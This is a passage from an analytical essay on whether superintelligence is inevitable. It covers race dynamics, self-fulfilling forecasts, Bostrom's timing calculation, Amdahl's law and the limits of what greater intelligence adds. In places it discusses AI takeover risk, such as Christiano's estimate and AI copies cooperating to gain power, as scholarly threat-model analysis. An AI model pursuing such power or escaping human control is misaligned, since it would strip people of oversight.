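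Critics of the statement made that objection. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a unilateral ban would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whose head had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people had signed an earlier letter to ask for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading laboratory agreed to one.

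The American government has so far refused to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". His refusal is strong evidence that an agreement will be difficult while he is in office, but it doesn't show that slowing down is impossible.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company still gains most by racing while the others hold back, it could sign the accord and race anyway. The auditors could still make it easier for companies to check on one another,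 as they need to do in a trust dilemma.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help each government learn about accidents that the other would otherwise hide, but it does not limit which AI systems either country may train.

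## What believing in inevitability does

Even if competition did make machine superiority unstoppable, it would not follow that trying to influence it is pointless. Ancient philosophers called that inference the Idle Argument, and Cicero records it in *On Fate* (44 BC). Applied to illness, the argument is that if you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are not, a doctor will make no difference. One or the other must be true, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

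Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that fate settles everything, but he rejected the Idle Argument. He replied that fate can settle an outcome together with the actions that lead to it. Even if Laius is fated to have a son, he will not have one without sleeping with a woman. Likewise, you may be fated to recover because you are fated to call a doctor. The argument depends on reading "you will recover" as "you would recover whatever you did", and only the second would make the doctor useless.

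A forecaster can therefore be sure that machines will overtake people and still think that the date, the owners and the machines' goals depend on what people do before then. The Idle Argument would also give the builders a reason to stop work, because superintelligence would arrive whether or not they continued. Companies that call it inevitable keep hiring engineers, so they must think that the work changes something, even if it affects only who profits.

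Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, finds a similar tension in six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Witnesses from technology companies described AI as inevitable but also warned that heavy regulation could hold it back. Both claims can be true if AI is inevitable worldwide but regulation could hold it back in the United States, since strict American laws might only move the research abroad. In that case, it is inevitable only that somebody will build the technology, and Americans can still choose whether to build it themselves.

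### "Someone else will build it anyway"

An engineer who works on a dangerous technology may say that refusing would change nothing, because someone else would do the work. That is true only if someone else would do the same thing at the same time and with the same consequences. Substitutes usually differ in at least one of these ways. They may take longer or be less careful.

Some companies use the second difference to justify taking part. If somebody is going to build superintelligence, they argue, it had better be somebody responsible. Suppose that a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one a 20% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the careless one builds the machine and the risk is 20%. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 15%. But suppose the competition makes both of them hurry,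 which adds six percentage points to each one's risk. The overall risk is then

0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 26% = 21%,

which is slightly worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. So "someone else will build it anyway" does not settle whether a careful company should join. The answer depends on how the others react, and the company has an obvious interest in thinking that they won't.

A country can benefit from moving slowly even when others go ahead. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and it was soon on sale in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, kept asking for more evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than two dozen known cases were in the United States. Kelsey helped protect Americans without having to stop sales in other countries. The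 comparison is imperfect, because thalidomide harmed only the families who used it, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence built abroad could harm everyone. Even so, a country that comes second can learn from the first one's accidents, provided the first accident is survivable.

Noah Smith thinks delay would achieve little. "If an intelligence explosion is possible, it's going to happen," he wrote in November on his blog Noahpinion, adding that people can probably do little to affect how it turns out. He argues that if the explosion would otherwise come in 2032, halving the pace of progress would delay it only until 2037, and preventing it would take a complete halt. Smith thinks frightened governments could arrange a slowdown, but he does not "for one minute" believe they could arrange a halt. He relies here on Vinge's argument from competition. He also does not expect help from alignment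 research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, because he thinks that in a sudden explosion the superintelligent AI would decide on its own alignment.

Smith's argument is better than the Idle Argument because he gives a reason why each kind of effort would fail, but the reasons are not equally good. Five years is a long time in this field; five years ago, ChatGPT did not exist. People would also have trained the system that started an explosion, so its first decisions about its successors would depend partly on their work. If it tried to pass on its goals, that early work could affect everything that followed. Nobody knows whether goals would survive such a process, but Smith's argument works only if they would not, or at least if people have no influence over the initial goals.

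### How a prediction can cause what it predicts

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

The same could happen with a belief about technology. Suppose that investors will fund a project only if they think it has at least a 30% chance of success, and that its chance is 50% with their money but only 5% without it. Optimistic investors would fund the project and pessimistic ones would not, and in either case its resulting chance of success would justify their initial belief. If machines overtook people this way, the prediction that they would do so would have come true, but the claim that nobody could have prevented it would be false.

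The semiconductor industry provides the best evidence that a forecast can guide investment. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers came to plan their products around that schedule because each expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up. Moore later called his prediction more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. But it also depended on engineers finding a way to make each generation of smaller components.

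AI has its own example of a failed belief. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Governments funded the field generously for a while, then cut their support in the 1970s when the results disappointed them. Nobody at the time had the computers or methods to make the prediction come true.

Some anecdotal evidence comes from today's AI companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, despite his warnings, had helped DeepMind get early funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who calls belief in AGI the most important predictor of success for organisations in recent decades. Roon adds that organisations drift towards bringing AGI about faster, whatever their original goal. These are insiders'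 impressions, and people more readily notice the believers who got rich than those who went bankrupt.

Investors also don't need to think that superiority is inevitable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate subcommittee that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. An investor who accepted that figure and gave AGI only a 1% chance would still value the prospect at $140 trillion. One who was certain that AGI would arrive without their money could even wait and buy the finished product. Belief that AGI is possible and profitable therefore explains the spending well enough, and the claim that belief in inevitability increases it is conjecture.

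Belief in inevitability has a clearer role in a race, at least in theory. Fisher and Severini think belief in transformative AI creates pressure to be first. In a trust dilemma, a government that is sure its rival will build superintelligence regardless has no reason to hold back. Its own project then gives the rival a reason to race, even if the rival had been willing to stop.

A mistaken belief about a rival helped to start the Manhattan Project, and the project continued after the belief was corrected. The scientists who urged the United States to develop an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. The German army had given up on a full-scale bomb project by 1942, but the Americans did not know that. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to fear, he left the project. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and by then the work had other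 purposes, including the war against Japan.

In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such rhetoric could do damage even without a race, by encouraging developers to cut corners and making cooperation harder. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Leach records plenty of race rhetoric in the Senate. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, wanted to preserve the American lead, and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Neither remark shows that rhetoric caused a policy, because a government with a real rival would probably talk the same way.

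### Resignation

Psychologists have found that people sometimes come to like what they cannot prevent. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people, telling some that George W. Bush was likely to win and others that Al Gore was. Supporters of both parties rated a candidate as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People without a party did not, which suggests the effect depends on caring about the outcome.

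In 2012 Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons asked volunteers to read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the change was definite viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who read that it was likely but might still fail viewed it less favourably, apparently because they resented a restriction they could still resist. If people respond to AI in the same way, calling superintelligence inevitable could lead them to accept it, while calling it probable could lead them to oppose it.

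That condition is doubtful. A speed limit is familiar, and a government can truthfully promise to introduce one, whereas many people will not believe a company that says superintelligence is certain. Laurin also found in field studies published in 2018 that anticipation may not be enough. People in San Francisco became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles once it took effect, although they had already known it was coming. No survey experiment appears to have tested whether describing AI as inevitable lowers support for regulating it. Researchers could do this cheaply by giving one group an article that presents superintelligence as certain and another an article that presents it as a choice, then asking both about the same law.

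Studies of related beliefs do not show what believing in inevitability does. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses European survey data and finds that people who fear AI may become uncontrollable are also more likely to worry that regulation is insufficient, so they do not seem resigned. But this is a correlation, and the study cannot show whether either attitude causes the other. A person can also think AI might become uncontrollable without thinking that its development is unavoidable.

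Leach thinks senators took up the industry's belief in inevitability. One example is the genie metaphor. Dally told the subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put it back. But Booker said this at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third, so Booker cannot have got the phrase, which is an old cliché, from Dally's testimony.

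Leach's better example is Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings and said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach thinks this shows how belief in inevitability stops legislators from considering limits on development. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Blumenthal seems to have dismissed a pause as unrealistic but supported licensing.

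The wider public does not look resigned either. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. These figures make it hard to claim that companies' talk of inevitability has persuaded most people to give up, though support for restrictions might have been even higher without it.

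*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasts. It criticises technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic and dictates how society changes. It argues that some scenarios of AI catastrophe show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although real people would organise and fight back. Opposition could fail, but a forecaster who leaves it out has assumed part of the conclusion.

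The strongest evidence of resignation comes from the people building AI, and it is anecdotal. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, told *The New York Times* about a "feeling of inevitability and helplessness" among them. She said some want an outside force to stop them but feel they cannot stop on their own. One would expect this from competitors who each fear being the only one to hold back, and a law that binds all of them would address that fear.

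### The authority of people who claim to know the future

If superintelligence is certain to come, the people who claim to understand it best have a strong case for being heard on how to prepare. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology "prophets" exploit this by presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) makes a related argument through a close reading of essays by Altman and Amodei. Altman describes how people learned to turn sand into computer chips and then into intelligent systems, which he calls possibly "the most consequential fact about all of history so far". The paper objects to the word "fact" because particular companies and investors decided to build these systems, and a reader who sees only a fact may not think to ask who decided or whether they should have.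 The paper describes Altman's style fairly, but two essays cannot show how readers react to it. Governments would also consult the companies even if nobody thought superintelligence was inevitable, because the companies have the technical knowledge.

Governments can lend their authority to a prediction. On 29 September 2026, hours after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites and reports, as far as the law allows. It justifies the change on the grounds that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the older term came into use.

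The order has so far changed only the name. Its full text, which Hindustan Times printed, keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence until the President or Congress replaces it. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so an ordinary spam filter counts as Super Intelligence. The order gave the President's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition that reflects the abilities of the latest systems.

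The order could make it harder to discuss whether superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is unavoidable, though it does not claim that it is. A voter who hears that the era of Super Intelligence has begun may conclude that there is nothing left to decide. A politician who wants to ban superintelligence now has to explain that the ban would not cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. When the news site Common Dreams reported a warning about superintelligence in November, in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, it already had to explain that the speaker did not mean Trump's new word for AI. Hindustan Times reports that the name is also meant to improve the public's opinion of AI, but it is too early to know whether it will.

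### Likely does not mean unavoidable

Belief that machines will probably surpass people has also inspired much of the work to make them safe. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI does not think human ability is an upper limit for AI, and would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. It expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. But it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this, and it wants governments to act quickly. It would have no reason to ask for this if it thought superintelligence was impossible.

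Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models on human feedback, makes a similar case in lectures reproduced by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He therefore concludes that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and the institutions to stop later if they need to.

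*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that the rival narratives about AI, including those about extinction, each present their path as predetermined. MIRI and Christiano are difficult to fit into this account because they describe where the present path leads so that people will leave it. Such a warning can be a self-defeating prophecy, which succeeds when people act on it and prevent what it predicts. It can also misfire, as Altman's remark about Yudkowsky suggests, if some of the audience hears only that the technology is powerful.

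People who think superintelligence is unavoidable can still support safety research, because they may hope to influence what kind of machine is built. But they have no reason to support a ban, since they believe it cannot work. People who think superintelligence is likely but avoidable can support both. The two beliefs differ in practice over whether stopping is an option, and a poll that measures only how likely people think superintelligence is would miss this difference.

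Critics of talk about extinction complain that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risks, some read about immediate risks, some read about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe.

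One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The third and larger experiment did not reproduce this, finding a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from chance. A few headlines are little exposure compared with years of news, and the experiments measured ordinary people's worries, not how legislators spend their time or research funders spend their budgets. They also did not test whether calling AI inevitable discourages people from acting.

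Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the executive whose warning Common Dreams reported. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thinks models are now intelligent enough to greatly surpass people in every field and lack only know-how, experimentation and what he calls plumbing. He complained about the industry's lazy belief in inevitability and about the idea that the only problem left is how to build superintelligence safely. He wants the industry to leave its "default path" and build technology that gives people more control over their lives.

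Wang expects superintelligence but denies that it is inevitable. Those views are consistent, but it is less clear what he thinks people could still prevent. In a second post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever. "This path" could mean superintelligence itself or only the loss of human control over it. He also praised Meta for delaying its Muse model by months and noted that Mark Zuckerberg had called on every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement. An appeal to leadership can increase the authority of the people making it, as a claim of inevitability can.

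Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* observes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on the default path. Wang may be right about inevitability even though he runs a superintelligence laboratory, but he cannot defend the laboratory by saying that superintelligence will come whatever Meta does. He would have to argue that Meta's participation improves the outcome, which depends partly on whether it makes the other companies hurry.

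## What greater intelligence would add

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to make all later inventions, so he called it the last one people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The companies now trying to build such a machine make similar promises. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman raised the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or even a month. He also argued that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

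In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. That might include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. For developing countries, his dream scenario is economic growth of 20% a year, which would double an economy in less than four years. He admits that the medical list will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

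### The cost of waiting

If superintelligence could do all this, delaying it would mean deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because everyone alive today will die anyway if nothing changes. He therefore rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

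His simplest calculation starts from an average remaining life expectancy of 40 years. He assumes that superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

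People could also make the machine safer before launching it, but some of them would die of ordinary causes in the meantime. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and researchers reduce it by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best wait is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If researchers halve the risk every year, the best wait is just under four years. If they reduce it by only a hundredth each year, waiting gains so little that launching immediately is better.

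Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so he favours moving quickly until it exists. He would then perhaps pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He doesn't present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

The figure of 97% depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, and the nine-year wait would become about 20 years. Slow medical trials would make little difference, since the break-even risk would still be about 96% if the treatments arrived ten years after the launch. It would fall much further, to about 51%, if people were going to find the same treatments for ageing in 30 years without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable breakthrough of this kind could justify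 a much longer delay.

Bostrom also counts only the interests of people already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations should accept far less risk of extinction, and he leaves that calculation for later work. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that people would quote the calculation in favour of acceleration despite Bostrom's disclaimers. They may well, but the calculation is sound for someone who accepts its assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that superintelligence would cure ageing, which depends on how much of medical progress comes from intelligence.

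### Returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return on something is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else held fixed. An air force with 100 planes and 100 pilots gains little from another 100 pilots. Amodei suggests applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

He names five things that can keep the returns low. One is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Another is missing data, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Estimating how often a slightly bent coin lands heads poses the same problem on a small scale. After ten tosses, the estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, however clever the person making it is.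 Reducing the error to 1.6 points takes 1,000 tosses.

Some systems are also too chaotic to predict far ahead. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days. Amodei's other two limits are the laws of physics and human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits.

Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes it as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so raising it is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. The bound follows naturally from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, because nobody can learn more from a set of data than it contains. In the coin example, ordinary statistics already reaches that bound. Chollet grants that clever people have not quite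 reached it, and nobody knows how far from it they are on harder problems.

Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks scientists could have made many of them years earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

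The history of CRISPR supports him only partly. Japanese researchers noticed the strange repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it did. In 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica worked out that it was probably a defence against viruses, mainly by comparing published DNA sequences. This took insight, but many of the sequences he used had not been published in 1987. Other researchers then had to confirm the idea with experiments on bacteria. A cleverer biologist might have saved several years, but probably not all 25.

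### Thinking and experiment

Kevin Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. On his blog, The Technium, he argues that no mind could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific literature. Nor, in his view, would physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's learn anything new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer simulations help, but they run faster than what they model only because they leave something out, and someone has to check in the real world that the omission didn't matter. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, though he doesn't think the results would be instant.

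Reading existing research can be enough to suggest a new treatment. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments. But it took a controlled trial, published three years later, to show that fish oil helped some patients.

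AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has predicted over 200 million structures, far more than laboratories could have measured. It learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over five decades. So intelligence can replace many new experiments in a field that already has a lot of experimental data.

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, a debate published on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagined a program that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but 1,000 times as fast. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thinks almost anyone would call such a program superintelligent, especially if it could work with thousands of similar copies of itself and other geniuses.

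Pinker replied that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so speed alone would hardly help. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories, a search that runs 1,000 times as fast covers theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson rightly answered that his program already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and that he is speeding up this talent rather than a blind search.

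Pinker's better reply is that scientists learn from particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, which would not produce data any faster if scientists thought faster. "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold," he wrote. For the fast Einstein, a one-week experiment would feel like 19 years of waiting. In Walker's podcast episode *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Pinker cites randomised trials of medical treatments as an example. The physicist David Deutsch agrees that experiments take time however fast a machine thinks.

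Greater intelligence could have sped up some of the work on general relativity, but not all of it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, so a faster-thinking Einstein could have checked his equations against that discrepancy at once. But to test his prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight, he would still have needed astronomers to photograph an eclipse, which they did successfully in 1919.

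### What remains when thinking is instant

Thorstad's point that one slow step can hold up a whole process has a formula, which goes back to the computer designer Gene Amdahl in 1967. If thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a drug programme takes ten years. The table gives the factor for a programme that is mostly testing and for one that is mostly thinking:

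| Years spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 8 of 10 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |

If a ten-year programme consists of two years of thinking and eight years of other work, even unlimited intelligence could make it at most 1.25 times as fast. Thinking ten times faster would achieve almost all of that gain. If thinking takes eight of the ten years, the limit is five times as fast.

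Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is an extreme case. In January 2020 the American company settled on a design within two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, so a superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of the 11 months that passed before American regulators authorised the vaccine.

By the same formula, Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology is possible only if no more than a tenth of the original time remains. He doesn't expect faster thinking alone to achieve that. In his view, other factors limit intelligence at first, but it "increasingly routes around" them, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. If a better method cut the eight years of testing to four and thinking took no time, the drug programme would be 2.5 times as fast, twice the supposed maximum.

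People have already found such shortcuts. In the 1990s, American regulators began to accept a fall in the amount of HIV in the blood as evidence that a drug worked. Companies could then finish a trial in months instead of waiting to see which patients died. But a shortcut can be wrong. Doctors used to give heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives. In 1989, a large trial found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo. Reasoning about heartbeats had not revealed this, and researchers learned it only by following patients.

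Deutsch gives a reason to think that a broad intelligence might find shortcuts that specialists miss. In 1900, nobody who wanted to generate more electricity would have thought of studying the uranium atom, and a researcher who looked only for better steam engines would never have arrived at nuclear power. But a better route can still be slow, as physicists needed four decades of experiments to get from radioactivity to a working reactor.

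Amdahl's formula also measures only how long one project takes, not how many projects succeed or run at once. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better choices raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before. Many discoveries are independent, as Amodei notes, so AI researchers could pursue them at the same time. But trials need patients, laboratories and money, and a million automated biologists would compete for them.

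### Software, mathematics and an enzyme

Programmers can test code within seconds, so AI should have large effects on software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If the 180% increase means coding became 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's formula would give a 30% increase in releases when coding is about 36% of the work. This is only a rough illustration, because developers may also use AI to write more code than they need.

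The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what breaks after release. The missing downloads suggest that demand is a further limit, since a program can pass all its tests without anyone wanting it, and people have limited time to try new software.

Mathematical results are also quick to check, and they need no laboratory work. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Clay Institute's prize problems. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The formally checked results suggest that greater intelligence adds a lot in fields where results can be checked quickly.

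Even in mathematics, where a formal check can establish that a theorem is true, mathematicians still have to read the paper to learn why it is true and whether it matters. If each manuscript took an expert 20 hours, one person reading full-time would need about eight years to get through the whole collection.

The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh sees OpenAI's claimed proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as an early sign of what self-improving AI could achieve across science. This inference is weak for laboratory science because, unlike a mathematical proof, a new drug must be tested in patients.

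Claude's role in one discovery in biology is already disputed. Reuters reported in September that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude began with the results of years of human research. This would fit Wang's view that current models lack know-how and experimentation more than intelligence.

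Despite the dispute, Claude may still have contributed something, since a good idea can complete years of work by other people, as Mojica's did. Measuring that contribution would require knowing how long the researchers would have needed without Claude, and nobody can rerun the project to find out. Biologists could get better evidence by giving several similar problems to teams with and without the model, then counting how many predictions experiments confirm. Such a comparison could take years, whereas a Lean proof can take a day to check.

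### Intelligence and power

Curing cancer and controlling a government require different things. Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence in conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person he was talking to objected that, by this definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

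Legg and Hutter's definition sounds almost the same, but their measure avoids the problem because every agent faces the same environments. A president has an army and a civil service that a physicist lacks, so comparing their achievements doesn't show what intelligence adds. The comparison has to be between people or machines that start with the same resources.

Patel thinks power comes less from clever scheming than from the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Physicists do not run the world, and training a model to write better code does not obviously bring it closer to running it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

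Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than that of individuals. That evidence is shaky, because many national IQ figures come from small or unrepresentative samples, and because rich countries can afford better schools. Higher IQ may make a country richer, but wealth may also raise test scores. Trevithick's example is enough to show that a society can profit from an invention that brings its inventor little power.

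People can also know what to do but lack the means to do it. In May 1941, codebreakers gave the British commander on Crete detailed information about the coming German invasion. Germany captured the island anyway, partly because the defenders had too few aircraft, radios and heavy weapons. The defenders also misread some of the information, so better planning might have saved them, but it could not have supplied the equipment they lacked.

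One of Patel's readers argues that few powerful people are geniuses because power also takes charisma, ambition and a tolerance for risk. Intelligence could still be an important factor. Another reader thinks cooperation will favour the machines. A large group of people on the savannah is far stronger than one person alone, and an AI can form a group by copying itself. The copies can also share what they learn far more easily than people can. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would do as many hours of thinking as 42 million people working 40-hour weeks.

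Running many copies of one model would give the machines a workforce, but the copies would share the model's weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. People would also still have to grant the machines authority, though they could do this voluntarily. A bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan has given it some power over its customers, and if the decisions are profitable, other banks will want to do the same.

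Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. People could keep the legal right to overrule such firms but find that right harder to exercise. For example, a manager can overrule an automated department as long as someone else still knows how to do its work.

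## Objections to superiority as a goal

People can want the cures for diseases and cheap energy that companies promise from superintelligence without wanting machines that outperform humans at everything. Critics of superiority as a goal think it is a poor way to achieve such ends. Some object that it is too vague to guide research, and others worry about what would happen if a company achieved it.

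### Six problems with AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that pursuing AGI worsens six existing problems in AI research. Its objections apply at least as well to superintelligence, which is no easier to define.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one problem the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to agree because they use the same word for different goals. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports cited in their paper, OpenAI agreed with Microsoft that it would have achieved AGI only once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A very popular product could earn that much without being able to do most jobs.

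A vague goal can also make bad science worse by making weak claims hard to refute. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise researchers who treated a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". No result could count against that claim unless someone first shows that this ability corresponds to human imagination.

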